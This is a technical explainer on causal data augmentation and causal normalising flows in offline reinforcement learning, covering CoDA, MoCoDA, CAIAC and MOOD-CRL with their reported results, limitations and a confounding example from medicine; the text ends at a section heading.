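Bayesian training can fail when every network in the ensemble is wrong about an unrecorded situation. A causal graph can help because it limits which variables may affect each prediction. Suppose a robot's records show it pushing either of two boxes to the edge of a table, but never show both boxes there at once. An ordinary network takes the whole scene as input, so a scene with both boxes at the edge is outside its training data. But if the boxes are not touching, each box's next position depends only on its own current position and on the robot, both of which the records cover.

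For a state with $k$ parts whose random disturbances are independent, this idea becomes

$$P(s'\mid s,a) = \prod_{i=1}^{k} P_i\big(x_i' \mid \mathrm{Pa}_i\big)$$

Here $x_i'$ is the next state of part $i$, and $\mathrm{Pa}_i$ is the set of its *parents*, the variables with arrows into it. A model with this form is *factored*. It can predict a scene that never occurs in the records, as long as the records cover each part's parents.

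### Swapping parts that do not interact

A single causal graph for all situations usually needs many arrows. Any two billiard balls can collide, so the graph needs arrows between every pair, even though most balls do not affect each other at a given moment. *Counterfactual Data Augmentation using Locally Factored Dynamics* (Pitis, Creager and Garg, 2020) therefore introduced *local causal models*, which each cover only some states and actions and leave out any arrow that has no effect there. For example, when a robot's two arms are far apart, the local model has no arrows from one arm to the other.

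Their method, CoDA, uses these local models to build new transitions from recorded ones:

1. Take two recorded transitions. For each, compute a *mask*, a table of zeros and ones that marks which parts of the state and action affect each part of the next state.
2. Use the masks to find groups of variables that have no connection to the rest.
3. Choose a group that is separate in both transitions. Copy its state, action and next state from one transition into the other.
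4. Compute the mask for the new state and action, and discard the new transition if the copied group is no longer separate.
5. Calculate the reward for the new transition, using either a known reward function or one learned from the data.

CoDA takes every movement in the new transition from recorded data, so it does not have to predict any. It does need a reliable mask. The mask can come from a simple rule, such as treating objects more than 10 cm apart as independent, or from a network trained to predict the next state.

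Given 1,000 records of two independent objects, CoDA can combine any recorded movement of one object with any recorded movement of the other. This gives up to 1,000,000 combinations, including the original 1,000. Three objects would give up to a billion. The new combinations add no evidence about how each individual object moves, since the data still contain only 1,000 examples for each.

The million is an upper limit because some swaps are invalid. Suppose two small pucks, one red and one blue, slide along the same track.

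| Transition | Red puck | Blue puck | Valid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record 1 | 2 → 3 | 8 → 7 | recorded |
| Record 2 | 5 → 6 | 3 → 2 | recorded |
| Red from record 2, blue from record 1 | 5 → 6 | 8 → 7 | yes |
| Red from record 1, blue from record 2 | 2 → 3 | 3 → 2 | no |

In the last row, the recorded movements would take the pucks through each other. Real pucks would collide, so neither movement is correct for this combination, and the check in step 4 should reject it. CoDA also cannot reuse the blue puck's movement from a record in which it bounced off the red one, because that movement depended on the red puck.

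These rejections make collisions rarer in the enlarged dataset. If 50 of the 1,000 records are collisions, the other 950 allow up to 902,500 collision-free combinations, so the share of collisions falls from 5% to almost zero. Pitis and colleagues limited this bias by choosing the ratio of real to generated data in advance.

Two transitions can also have the same graph but follow different rules. For example, pucks may move independently in two rooms, but if only one has an icy floor, a movement copied from it would be wrong in the other. A swap is valid only if the copied part follows the same rule in both original transitions and in the new one.

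### What CoDA gained in 2020

Pitis and colleagues tested CoDA offline on a version of the video game Pong with continuous movements. The state has three parts, the ball and two paddles. A trained policy with added noise collected the data, and TD3 learned from this data without a policy constraint. The table gives average success rates (%) over ten training runs.

| Recorded transitions | Records only | With data from a learned world model | With CoDA, 1 generated per record | With CoDA, 3 generated per record |
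|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | 13.2 | 18.5 | 43.8 | 40.9 |
| 50,000 | 22.8 | 36.6 | 66.6 | 64.4 |
| 100,000 | 63.0 | 66.4 | 77.8 | 82.7 |
| 250,000 | 78.2 | 77.9 | 85.0 | 87.8 |

CoDA improved results about as much as doubling the number of records. Generating five transitions per record gave slightly worse results than generating three, which Pitis and colleagues attribute to the change in the data distribution. The policy that collected the data could already play Pong, so this experiment shows that CoDA makes better use of limited data, but it does not test whether a learner can solve a task that is absent from the data.

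An online experiment with four bouncing shapes compared two uses of the same network. The agent learned faster than without extra data when the network supplied only the mask for CoDA, but did poorly when the network generated whole transitions. Recognising which objects interact can thus be easier than predicting exactly where they will go. The agent learned fastest with the simulator's true mask, so errors in the learned mask still slowed learning.

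### Recombining parts that share a cause

CoDA can swap only groups that are completely separate. If one robot arm can push either of two boxes, its position and action are parents of both boxes. A box's movement from one record may then be incompatible with the arm's movement from another. *MoCoDA* (Pitis, Creager and colleagues, 2022) handled such cases by adding a world model.

MoCoDA divides the possible states and actions into *local neighbourhoods*, each with its own causal graph. For example, two boxes may be far apart in one neighbourhood and close enough to push each other in another. The world model receives the state, the action and a mask that specifies which graph applies, and it predicts each part using only that part's parents in the graph. When the boxes are far apart, moving one therefore cannot change the model's prediction for the other.

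MoCoDA next chooses new states and actions for the model. It fits a separate probability distribution to each set of parents in the records, then samples one set at a time, keeping any shared variables fixed. For the two boxes, it might draw an arm position, an action and a position for box 1, and then draw a position for box 2 given the same arm position and action. Each parent set should then resemble the records, though the full combination may be new. Among all distributions that match the records for each parent set, MoCoDA aims for the one with the highest entropy, which removes any correlation between the boxes that the shared variables don't explain.

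The generated data can still contain too few rare combinations. If each of two independent boxes is at the edge in 1% of records, both are at the edge in only 0.01% of generated states. MoCoDA can therefore rebalance the samples to spread them more evenly or to favour states that matter for the intended task.

Finally, the world model predicts one step from each sampled state and action, a reward function assigns a reward to the result, and an offline RL algorithm trains on both the recorded and generated transitions. Errors do not compound because the model predicts only one step.

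Policy regularisation is still useful here. TD3+BC, for example, now keeps the policy near the actions in the enlarged dataset instead of only the recorded ones. The policy can therefore move further from the recorded data, but its safety then depends on the graph and the world model.

### How many records a factored model needs

Pitis and colleagues proved a bound for problems with finitely many states and actions. Let $\epsilon$ be the largest allowed error in any predicted distribution, and $\delta$ the allowed probability of exceeding it. If there are $m$ neighbourhoods, each with $k$ separate mechanisms of equal size, a sufficient number of records is

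$$N_{\text{factored}} = \frac{c\,m\,k^2\,\big(|S|^2|A|/m^2\big)^{1/k}\,L}{\epsilon^2}$$

where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, $L = \log(|S||A|/\delta)$ and $c$ is a constant. The corresponding bound for an unfactored model is

$$N_{\text{unfactored}} = \frac{c\,|S|^2|A|\,L}{\epsilon^2}$$

The important difference is the exponent $1/k$. Suppose there are five objects, each with ten states and its own two-setting control. There are then $10^5$ states and $2^5 = 32$ actions. The table is for a single neighbourhood, in which the objects never interact, and omits the common factor $cL/\epsilon^2$.

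| | Unfactored model | Factored model |
|---|---|---|
| Input combinations to learn | 3,200,000 | 20 for each object |
| Records needed per combination | 100,000 | 250 |
| Total | 320,000,000,000 | 5,000 |

Every record provides an example for all five objects, so the factored total is 20 × 250, without multiplying by five. With $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the common factor is about 1,800 times the constant $c$. If $c = 1$, the factored total is about 9 million and the unfactored total is about 600 trillion.

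Nine million is still more than the 3.2 million possible state-action pairs, so in this small problem the bound does not prove that the model generalises to missing pairs. With ten such objects, the factored total is about 66 million, compared with 10 trillion possible pairs, so the bound implies that the model is accurate for many pairs that never occur in the data.

The factored total grows with the number of neighbourhoods. With 1,000 neighbourhoods, the total for five objects rises from 5,000 to about 315,000 records, before multiplying by the common factor. The bound also assumes that the records are spread evenly over the parent combinations and that parent sets overlap little, so it does not guarantee such a saving in a neighbourhood where all five objects push against each other. Both totals suffice in the worst case, and a neural network that generalises well may need far fewer records.

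### Why the policy must train on the new combinations

An accurate factored model does not by itself produce a critic or policy that can handle new combinations, because the graph describes a single time step and a Q-value depends on everything that may happen afterwards. Two pool balls at opposite ends of a table do not affect each other over the next tenth of a second, but the best shot may depend on both because they could collide later.

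Dependencies between objects spread quickly. If five objects stand in a row and each can affect its neighbour in one step, the last object's position can depend on all five after four steps. A critic therefore usually cannot split its estimate into a separate value for each object, even when the reward has separate parts. Pitis and colleagues note that objects that never interact are an exception.

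In the two-box example, suppose the reward requires both boxes to be at the edge. The records contain no such state, so a critic trained only on them never encounters a success, even if the world model could predict one perfectly. MoCoDA solves this by generating states with both boxes near the edge and training the critic and policy on them.

Short rollouts from recorded states may not be enough. In a simple navigation task, five-step rollouts with random actions did not fill the middle of the arena, which the best route had to cross. They also included actions whose outcomes the models predicted poorly.

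### MoCoDA's two tests

In the navigation task, the agent has to travel from the bottom left of a square to the top right. The 40,000 recorded transitions come from journeys that run either left to right or bottom to top, and together they form a path with a right angle. The shortest route is a diagonal, which was not recorded. Horizontal and vertical movements are independent except in the top right quarter, where each control affects both coordinates.

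Pitis and colleagues compared an unfactored model, a model that wrongly assumed independence everywhere, and a locally factored model. The table gives their mean squared errors, multiplied by 100.

| States and actions tested | Unfactored | Independent everywhere | Locally factored |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the records | 0.14 | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| Recombined by MoCoDA | 0.95 | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| Chosen at random | 4.40 | 3.17 | 2.03 |

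The unfactored model was the least accurate on new combinations, but an ordinary test on held-out records would have ranked it first because it was the most accurate on familiar data. The locally factored model was about six times less accurate on random states than on recombined ones. The graph helped little where the records did not cover the parent sets.

The recombined data also led to better policies. TD3+BC took an average of 40.0 steps to reach the goal after training on the records, compared with 21.0 after training on MoCoDA's data. CQL improved from 45.8 steps to 22.8. Data from the simpler CoDA worked almost as well, with averages of 21.4 steps for TD3+BC and 23.6 for CQL, because horizontal and vertical movement share no causes in most of the square.

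The harder test, HookSweep2, used a simulated robot arm holding a hook. The dataset had a million transitions from an expert that swept exactly one of two boxes to one side of a table. The new task was to sweep both boxes to the same side. The results table gives success rates (%), averaged over three training runs.

| Training data | BCQ | TD3+BC |
|---|---|---|
| Records only | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| MoCoDA | 20.7 | 38.7 |
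| MoCoDA, rebalanced for the task | 64.7 | 84.0 |
| MoCoDA with an unfactored model | 14.0 | 29.3 |
| Rebalanced, with an unfactored model | 15.3 | 26.0 |

This is strong evidence that recombination can make an otherwise unreachable task learnable, since both methods almost always failed with only the records. Even an unfactored model helped, so some of the gain came from practising in states with both boxes in new positions. But rebalancing produced a large improvement only with the factored model, whose predictions were presumably more reliable in the rarer combinations. CQL failed with every version of the data.

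The result also depended on human knowledge. Pitis and colleagues chose the rebalancing for the target task and wrote the mask by hand, treating the boxes as independent when they were more than 5 cm apart. They wrote the mask as if the hook always affected both boxes, which is false when it isn't touching them. This mistake is relatively safe because an unnecessary arrow only means the model needs data on more combinations, whereas a missing arrow can make it generate impossible transitions.

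### Later methods and the cost of a wrong mask

Later work found that errors in a learned mask can cancel CoDA's benefits. Armengol Urpí, Bagatella and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Action Influence Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation*, proposed a narrower method, CAIAC, that swaps only objects the robot is not affecting. For each object $j$ it estimates

$$C_j(s) = \mathbb{E}_{a}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(P(s'_j\mid s,a)\,\|\,P(s'_j\mid s)\big)\Big]$$

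The score is zero if the action makes no difference to the object's next state. CAIAC swaps objects whose score is below a threshold, and assumes that objects hardly ever affect each other. It also omits CoDA's final check, because the learned score may be unreliable for an unfamiliar combination, so a few impossible transitions can enter the training data.

One test used recordings of a robot in a simulated kitchen. The objects that the robot did not need to move often started the test in unfamiliar positions. The table gives success rates (%) for policies trained by imitating the data.

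| Task | No new data | CoDA with a learned mask | CAIAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kettle | 7 | 18 | 81 |
| Microwave | 1 | 7 | 75 |
| Sliding cabinet | 7 | 10 | 14 |
| Bottom burner | 1 | 1 | 13 |
| Light switch | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Hinged cabinet | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Armengol Urpí and colleagues suggest that the scores in the last four rows are low because the recordings lack some of the robot movements needed. The recordings do not show the arm moving directly from its usual starting pose to some of these objects, and swapping the surrounding objects cannot add that movement.

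In another task, where the robot had to push two cubes, CAIAC helped greatly with only a fifth of the data but made little difference with all 20,000 trajectories, which already covered the arrangements well. At both dataset sizes, CoDA with a learned mask did worse than training without any new data. The original CoDA experiments on a similar task used a handwritten mask.

In *Null Counterfactual Factor Interactions for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Chuck, Feng and colleagues (2025) developed a more accurate way to detect interactions. A model predicts how an object would move if another object were absent. If removing the other object makes the recorded movement much less likely, the method counts the two as interacting. In simulated robot-arm tests where half the cases were interactions, this method was wrong 5.1% of the time, compared with 43.7% for CoDA's attention-based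 approach. Chuck and colleagues used the detector to select useful experience for online learning and did not test it for offline swaps.

*RoCoDA* (Ameperosa, Collins and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to imitation learning. It changed parts of a scene that were irrelevant to the task while keeping the demonstrated action. It also moved and rotated objects together with the robot's actions, and reported better policies on five manipulation tasks. However, *It's Not Just More Demos* (2026) points out that a detail can be irrelevant in one state and important in another. A shadow, for example, may reveal an object's position, and changing it while keeping the action would teach the policy to ignore useful information.

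### New combinations and new values

A causal graph justifies some kinds of extrapolation but not others. Suppose a model of the frictionless cart and pole uses the causal graph described earlier and has learned the pole's motion correctly wherever it has data.

| Situation missing from the records | Does the graph justify a prediction for the pole? |
|---|---|
| A familiar combination of angle, angular velocity and push, at a new cart position | Yes, because cart position is not a cause |
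| A hard push on a leaning pole, when the records have hard pushes only on upright poles | No, because angle and push act together |
| A pole leaning further than in any record | No, because the angle itself is new |

New combinations are therefore safe only *between* parent sets, because the records have to cover the values within each parent set jointly. A graph also does not determine the effect of a single cause at an unseen value. Predicting that effect requires an assumption about the shape of the relationship, even with a more flexible model such as a causal normalising flow.

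Recent robot experiments provide some support for recombination. In *Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks* (2026), a policy trained on human demonstrations of 9 of the 27 possible combinations of object, container and destination succeeded about as often on the 18 unseen combinations as on those nine. The nine were chosen to cover pairs of choices, such as an object and a container, evenly. In a related task, the policy succeeded more often on a new combination when training had covered more of its pairs.

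*Compositional Generative Modeling from Decentralized Data* (2026) tested a planner on OGBench recordings of a robot moving a cube between four quarters of a table. The training data contained no diagonal moves, and the new planner handled these much better than the baselines did. Neither experiment used a causal graph to improve a policy through offline RL, so they support the general idea more than MoCoDA itself. *Relational Structural Causal Models* (2026) notes that relatively little research has examined how object-based methods perform on unseen combinations of objects.

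Contact remains the hardest case, in both prediction and the planning tests of Nam and colleagues. Three models given exact positions and angles had one-step errors only 19% to 32% higher when the task changed from pushing a block to avoiding it. When the new task involved stacking, their errors rose by a factor of 70 to 476, although from a very low starting point. These models had no causal graph, so the result does not show that a correctly factored model would fail.

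## Causal normalising flows and the MOOD-CRL experiments

MoCoDA builds a causal graph into its world model, but it still trains the policy with an algorithm that keeps the policy near the enlarged dataset. *Out-of-Distribution Adaptation in Offline RL* (Cho, How and Sun, 2024) proposed removing this constraint. Its method is MOOD-CRL ("model-based offline OOD-adapting causal reinforcement learning"). The world model in MOOD-CRL is a causal normalising flow, which combines a causal graph with an exact formula for the probability density of any transition. The journal version of the paper is *Out of Distribution Adaptation in Offline RL via Causal Normalizing Flows* (Cho and Sun, 2025).

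### Exact densities from invertible maps

A normalising flow is a neural network that turns data into simple noise, usually standard Gaussian, through steps that all have an exact inverse. Running it backwards turns noise into new data. If $T$ maps a data point $x$ to noise $u = T(x)$, and $p_u$ is the density of the noise, the change-of-variables formula gives the density of $x$:

$$\log p(x) = \log p_u\big(T(x)\big) + \log\big|\det \nabla T(x)\big|$$

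The last term corrects for how $T$ stretches or squeezes intervals. Suppose $T(x) = x/2$. The point $x = 2$ then maps to $u = 1$, where the standard Gaussian density is 0.242. Because the map halves every interval, the density at $x$ is half of that, 0.121, which matches the density at $x = 2$ of a zero-mean Gaussian with a standard deviation of 2.

Training adjusts $T$ to raise the average log-density of the records. With $d$ variables, the time needed to compute the determinant generally grows as $d^3$. Many flows avoid this cubic growth by being autoregressive, which means they put the variables in a fixed order and transform each one using only itself and the variables before it. The matrix of derivatives is then triangular, so its determinant is the product of the diagonal entries.

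### Masking a flow with a causal graph

Khemakhem, Monti and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Autoregressive Flows*, pointed out that this order can serve as a causal order, with causes before effects. Javaloy, Sánchez-Martín and Valera (2023), in *Causal normalizing flows*, showed how to build in a full causal graph. They use this example:

$$x_1 = u_1, \qquad x_2 = 2x_1 + u_2, \qquad x_3 = 3x_2 + u_3$$

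Solving for the noise gives $u_1 = x_1$, $u_2 = x_2 - 2x_1$ and $u_3 = x_3 - 3x_2$. Each noise term depends only on its own variable and that variable's direct causes. A flow from data to noise can therefore mask all other inputs, such as $x_1$ when computing $u_3$.

The model can then answer counterfactual questions. If a record has the values 1, 3 and 10, all three noise terms are 1. If $x_2$ had been 5 and $u_3$ had stayed at 1, $x_3$ would have been $3 \times 5 + 1 = 16$.

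Javaloy and colleagues proved that a flow with a valid causal order recovers each true noise term, up to an invertible transformation, if it reproduces the data distribution exactly. The proof requires an acyclic graph, invertible and differentiable mechanisms, and independent noise terms, which rules out confounders.

A good fit to the data does not guarantee accurate answers to counterfactual questions. On a simulated problem with nine variables, a flow that used the full causal graph and one that used only the causal order fitted the data equally well, but their counterfactual errors were 0.01 and 0.08 respectively.

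The method for answering such questions also applies only to values the original system could have produced, so it gives no guarantee about a push harder than any the behaviour policy could have made.

The mask guarantees the right dependencies only if the flow has a single layer. With two layers, the first can mix $x_1$ into the intermediate value for $x_2$, and the second can pass that value on to $u_3$. Javaloy and colleagues recommend a single layer, and suggest penalising forbidden dependencies during training for designs that lack this guarantee.

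MOOD-CRL's flow has five layers, and its training objective has no such penalty. For the cart and pole, the recorded push may depend on the cart's position, and the pole's motion depends on the push. If the graph includes both arrows, a five-layer flow could let the cart's position affect its prediction for the pole and so undo the benefit of the graph.

### How MOOD-CRL predicts a transition

A flow's input and output must have the same size, so it cannot directly turn a state and an action into a next state and a reward. For HalfCheetah, that would mean turning 23 numbers into 18. MOOD-CRL instead treats the whole transition, 41 numbers in this case, as one data point:

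1. Train a masked flow $F$ on the recorded transitions $(s, a, s', r)$.
2. For each record, make an incomplete transition $(s, a, s, 0)$, with the current state in place of the next state and zero in place of the reward.
3. Use $F$ to convert the incomplete and complete transitions into noise values $\tilde u$ and $u$. Train an ordinary network $G$ to predict $u$ from $\tilde u$.
4. To simulate a step, let the policy choose an action, form the incomplete transition and apply $F$, then $G$, then the inverse of $F$.
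5. Train the policy on the predicted rewards, with no deduction for uncertainty.

Cho and Sun fill in the missing next state with the current state because a continuous system usually changes little in one step. They set the reward to zero as a neutral starting value.

Suppose the next state is $s' = s + a$ plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. A perfect flow would compute the noise as $(s' - s - a)/0.1$. For $s = 2$ and $a = 0.5$, the incomplete transition has 2 in place of $s'$, so its noise value is −5. The correcting network should change this to 0, the middle of the noise distribution. The inverse map then gives the right prediction, $2 + 0.5 + 0.1 \times 0 = 2.5$.

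In this ideal case, $G$'s correct output for the next state's noise is 0 for every state and action, however far they are from the data. The flow contains all the information about the dynamics and could simulate the environment without $G$ by drawing the noise at random. A real flow is imperfect, so $G$ must compensate for what the flow has not learned. As described, $G$ is an ordinary network without a mask, so any of its outputs can depend on any of its inputs. The complete predictor may therefore include dependencies that are absent from the causal graph, even if the flow has none.

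$G$ also gives only one outcome for each state and action, so the simulation leaves out any randomness in the environment. Cho and Sun describe the method as counterfactual reasoning, but under the definitions used here its rollouts are interventions, because they do not reuse the noise from a particular recorded moment.

### A stopping rule instead of a penalty

MOOD-CRL has no reward penalty like MOPO's, but it ends a simulated episode when

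$$\log p_\theta(s, a, s', r) < \varepsilon$$

where $p_\theta$ is the flow's density. Cho, How and Sun chose the threshold $\varepsilon$ by experiment. The rule has the same purpose as NEUBAY's limit on ensemble disagreement.

This is still a limit set by the density of the data, because the log-density has two parts:

$$\log p(s,a,s',r) = \log p(s,a) + \log p(s',r \mid s,a)$$

The first part is low for any rare state-action pair, even if the prediction is accurate. In the example above, suppose that recorded states and actions each follow a standard Gaussian distribution, and ignore the reward. The table shows the results for a threshold of −5 and an action of 0.

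| State | Error in predicted next state | Log-density | Does the rollout continue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 | yes |
| 0 | 0.2 | −2.5 | yes |
| 4 | 0 | −8.5 | no |

The rule rejects a perfect prediction in an unfamiliar state and accepts a less accurate one in a familiar state. The second part of the log-density is a weak check on accuracy, because the same flow helps make the prediction and then scores it. If the flow has learned the wrong effect of an action, a prediction with this mistake can still have a high density.

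Stopping can also act as a penalty. The training objective adds up the rewards in the simulated episode, so ending it early removes later rewards. If a policy receives a reward of 1 per step and triggers the stopping rule after 200 of 1,000 steps, it loses 800. If later rewards would have been negative, the policy could instead gain by leaving the region covered by the data. NEUBAY reduces this problem by using a critic to estimate the return after the stop.

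*Let Offline RL Flow* (2022) uses a flow more restrictively. It trains the flow on recorded actions and limits the noise values that the policy can choose, which should keep the policy's actions within the training distribution. MOOD-CRL allows an unrecorded action if the density of the whole transition is above the threshold.

### When flow likelihoods miss unfamiliar data

The stopping rule works only if the flow assigns low density to unfamiliar transitions. *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2020) showed that flows trained on images often assign higher density to unfamiliar images than to familiar ones. For example, a flow trained on pictures of clothing gave higher density to handwritten digits than to clothing.

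Detection is often measured by the AUROC, which here is the probability that the flow assigns a higher density to a random familiar example than to a random unfamiliar one. Guessing gives 50%. A flow trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles scored only 6% when the unfamiliar images were house numbers. Kirichenko and colleagues found that flows mostly learn general features of images, such as neighbouring pixels having similar colours.

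They also proved that the training objective cannot prevent this. For any density with an upper limit and any finite set of unfamiliar points, there is another density that has the same values on the training data but is as high as you like at the unfamiliar points. Both fit the training data equally well, so the result depends on the network's design.

A point can also have high density without being typical. In a standard Gaussian with 41 variables, the log-density at the mean is 20.5 higher than the average log-density of samples, so a minimum-density threshold would never flag the mean, even though almost no samples lie near it.

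The evidence is better for tables of measurements, which resemble robot data more than images do. Kirichenko and colleagues found AUROCs between 71% and 88% on two physics datasets. *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (Kim, Phee and Yoon, 2026) compared flow likelihood with 13 other methods on 47 tabular datasets. Flow likelihood had the highest average AUROC, 86%, and fell below 50% on only one dataset.

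Kim and colleagues attribute this to tables having fewer variables than images and weaker correlations between them. Flow likelihood ranked third or lower on 28 datasets, and in 82% of these, the data varied in fewer than half as many independent directions as there were variables. Robot transitions may be close to this. If HalfCheetah's next state and reward are determined by its state and action, the 41 numbers in each transition vary in at most 23 independent directions, and correlations between joints could reduce this further.

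Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025) found in *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations* that likelihood became competitive for detecting out-of-distribution images when they applied it to the features of a pretrained network instead of the pixels. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) describes another correction, which uses the variance in likelihood across an ensemble of generative models. This requires training several networks instead of a single flow.

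A good average AUROC gives only limited reassurance for offline RL. These tests use unfamiliar examples from a fixed dataset, whereas policy optimisation searches for the transitions that lead to the highest predicted return. It can go wrong by finding just one region where the density is above the threshold and the predicted reward is much too high.

### Withholding three rows of a grid

Cho and Sun first tested the model's predictions on FrozenLake, a 15 by 15 grid in which an agent can move in four directions. If a wall or obstacle blocks the agent, it stays where it is. The squares are numbered from 0 at the top left to 224 at the bottom right, so moving up subtracts 15 and moving left subtracts 1. The training data covered squares 45 to 224, and the test data covered the top three rows.

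On the withheld rows, the causal flow made far smaller errors than an ordinary network. According to Cho, How and Sun, its only mistake was for moving up from the top row, where it could not learn about the upper wall from the training data.

Cho and Sun credit the causal architecture for the predictions about withheld squares, but a graph alone does not justify them, because a withheld square is a new value rather than a new combination of familiar values. The graph also has no irrelevant input to remove, because the next square depends on both the current square and the action.

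A simpler explanation is that MOOD-CRL starts from the current state's number and, for most moves, only has to adjust it by 1 or 15, as it did in training. The ordinary network had to produce the full state number for squares outside its training range. A network that predicted the change in state would have had a similar advantage, but the test did not include one.

The side walls are harder to explain this way, because the model has to infer from a single number that the agent is at the edge. The test also did not include a flow without a graph, so it cannot show whether the graph helped.

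### Four control tasks

The main experiments used Inverted Pendulum (a cart and pole) and the simulated robots Hopper, Walker and HalfCheetah. Cho and Sun made their own datasets by recording an agent as it learned online. The "low-quality" data came from the agent's first 2,000 episodes, so it lacked the better behaviour that the agent learned later. The "medium-quality" data came from episodes 2,000 to 3,000, cut to the same size.

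They trained policies inside the learned model with two algorithms. REINFORCE makes actions more likely when high returns follow them, and proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a newer method that limits the size of each policy update. Each result was an average over five training runs. The comparison included these methods:

- MOPO, with its uncertainty penalty
- an ordinary network as the world model, with no penalty
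- OptiDICE, which has no world model and learns how to reweight the recorded state-action pairs
- MOOD-RL, the same method as MOOD-CRL but without the causal graph
- online learning in the true environment

With low-quality data, MOOD-CRL's returns stayed close to the online learning curve or its lower edge. MOPO did poorly with REINFORCE. With PPO it was competitive, but Cho and Sun report that it did not match MOOD-CRL on any task. On HalfCheetah, MOPO did worse than even the ordinary network without a penalty. OptiDICE generally did worse than the methods with a world model.

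With medium-quality data, MOPO and the ordinary network barely improved on Inverted Pendulum, Walker and HalfCheetah, while MOOD-CRL and MOOD-RL improved steadily. Cho and Sun conclude that MOOD-CRL outperformed MOPO, OptiDICE and the ordinary network. They report learning curves but no table of scores, so the size of MOOD-CRL's lead is hard to compare with results in other papers.

The comparison with MOPO is weak evidence against uncertainty penalties. Cho and Sun list MOPO's architecture as a "single ensemble" with four layers of 512 units, which could mean one network or one ensemble of unstated size. *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that standard MOPO calculates the penalty from all seven of its networks, including the two it does not use to generate transitions.

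A single network's predicted standard deviation could still be used as a penalty, but every rollout would contain that network's mistakes. In MOPO's original tests on HalfCheetah's medium-replay data, replacing the ensemble with one network reduced the average return of a version without the penalty from about 5,600 to about 2,250.

MOPO also normally trains its policy with soft actor-critic, an algorithm that can reuse old data, on rollouts of only a few steps. Cho and Sun instead chose algorithms that learn from the current policy's rollouts, to expose differences between the models. This is a reasonable way to compare models, but it does not measure how well MOPO works as designed. Because the datasets are custom, there are also no published MOPO scores to check the results against.

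The ordinary network also lacks the stopping rule, because it has no likelihood that could trigger it. MOOD-CRL's advantage over that baseline could therefore come from better predictions, from stopping before they become poor, or from both. Cho and Sun did not test MOOD-CRL without the rule, or give the ordinary network a rule based on ensemble disagreement.

MOOD-CRL achieved a higher return than online learning in one case, HalfCheetah with PPO and low-quality data. Cho and Sun attribute this to small errors in the predicted states that happened to lead to good state-action pairs. They treat it as an isolated case because performance did not get worse.

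The result shows that the model's errors were large enough to change what the policy learned. Neither version of the paper specifies whether the return came from the true environment or from the model. If it came from the true environment, the errors helped by luck. If it came from the model, the rise could be model exploitation. In either case, a return close to the online curve does not prove that the model's predictions are accurate.

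### How much the causal graph contributes

MOOD-RL is the most direct test of the graph, because it removes only the causal information from the method. Cho, How and Sun report that it was competitive on all four tasks, which they attribute to predicting transitions in the noise space. Most of the gain over the other methods therefore seems to come from something both versions share, such as the flow, the starting guess or the stopping rule. The graph may help further, but the published results do not show a clear benefit.

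This could have several causes. The five-layer flow and the unmasked correcting network can both reintroduce dependencies that the graph rules out. The graph may also rule out few dependencies, since a robot's connected joints affect one another. Better running probably involves new speeds and joint angles, not only new combinations of familiar ones. MoCoDA's two-box task was a better test of causal recombination.

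Cho and Sun acknowledge that MOOD-CRL has no theoretical support, so it has no equivalent of the lower bound on real returns that motivates MOPO. They also report that it needs more computation as the state and action grow in size, and that modelling whole transitions makes this worse. The largest tasks they tested had 17 state variables and 6 action variables.

Cho, How and Sun took each causal graph from the simulator's documented dynamics. They argue that requiring a causal graph is not very restrictive in robotics, where basic physics often shows which variables affect which others. Where no graph is available, they suggest learning one from data first. Javaloy and colleagues warn that an incorrect graph can lead to poor predictions about interventions, and none of the MOOD-CRL experiments tested the method with an incorrect graph.

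## When the causal structure must be learned from biased records

MOOD-CRL took its causal graphs from a simulator's documentation. Hospitals and public roads have no such documentation, so a learner has to infer causes from the records, which can be misleading in two ways.

One problem is that the behaviour policy can produce *spurious correlations* in the records, which are associations that do not reflect an effect. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Causal Structured World Models* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a car whose speed depends on its pedals but not on its windscreen wipers. In records from rainy days, drivers slow down while the wipers are on, so a world model may learn that wipers slow the car. If the records include the drivers' use of the brake, they may contain enough information to correct the mistake.

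The other problem is a confounder. Because nobody recorded this hidden cause, the records lack the very information that would correct the mistake.

### A helpful treatment that looks harmful

da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*, describe doctors who choose aggressive treatment when they sense that a patient's condition is severe. Suppose that 1,000 patients have identical medical records, but half are mildly ill and half severely ill. The doctors can tell which is which, but they do not write it down.

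| Patients | Recovery with aggressive treatment | Recovery with standard care |
|---|---|---|
| 500 mildly ill | 45 of 50 (90%) | 360 of 450 (80%) |
| 500 severely ill | 225 of 450 (50%) | 15 of 50 (30%) |
| All, as recorded | 270 of 500 (54%) | 375 of 500 (75%) |
| If all 1,000 had this treatment | 70% | 55% |

Aggressive treatment helps both groups and would raise overall recovery by 15 percentage points. In the records, however, the recovery rate is 21 points lower among patients who received it, because most of them were severely ill.

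The survey expresses the difference with two formulas, in which $u$ is the hidden cause and $\mathrm{do}(a)$ marks an intervention:

$$\mathbb{E}[R\mid s,a] = \sum_u \mathbb{E}[R\mid s,a,u]\,P(u\mid s,a)$$

$$\mathbb{E}[R\mid s,\mathrm{do}(a)] = \sum_u \mathbb{E}[R\mid s,a,u]\,P(u\mid s)$$

For aggressive treatment, the first formula weights severe illness at 90%, its share among patients who had that treatment, while the second weights it at 50%, its share among all patients.

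A learner that relies on the recorded association will choose standard care for everyone, and 55% of patients will recover, compared with 64.5% under the doctors. Keeping the policy close to the doctors' only partly solves the problem. A policy that copies the recorded frequencies gives each treatment to a random half of the patients, and 62.5% recover, because the policy lacks the information the doctors had.

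### FOCUS: finding the causes with independence tests

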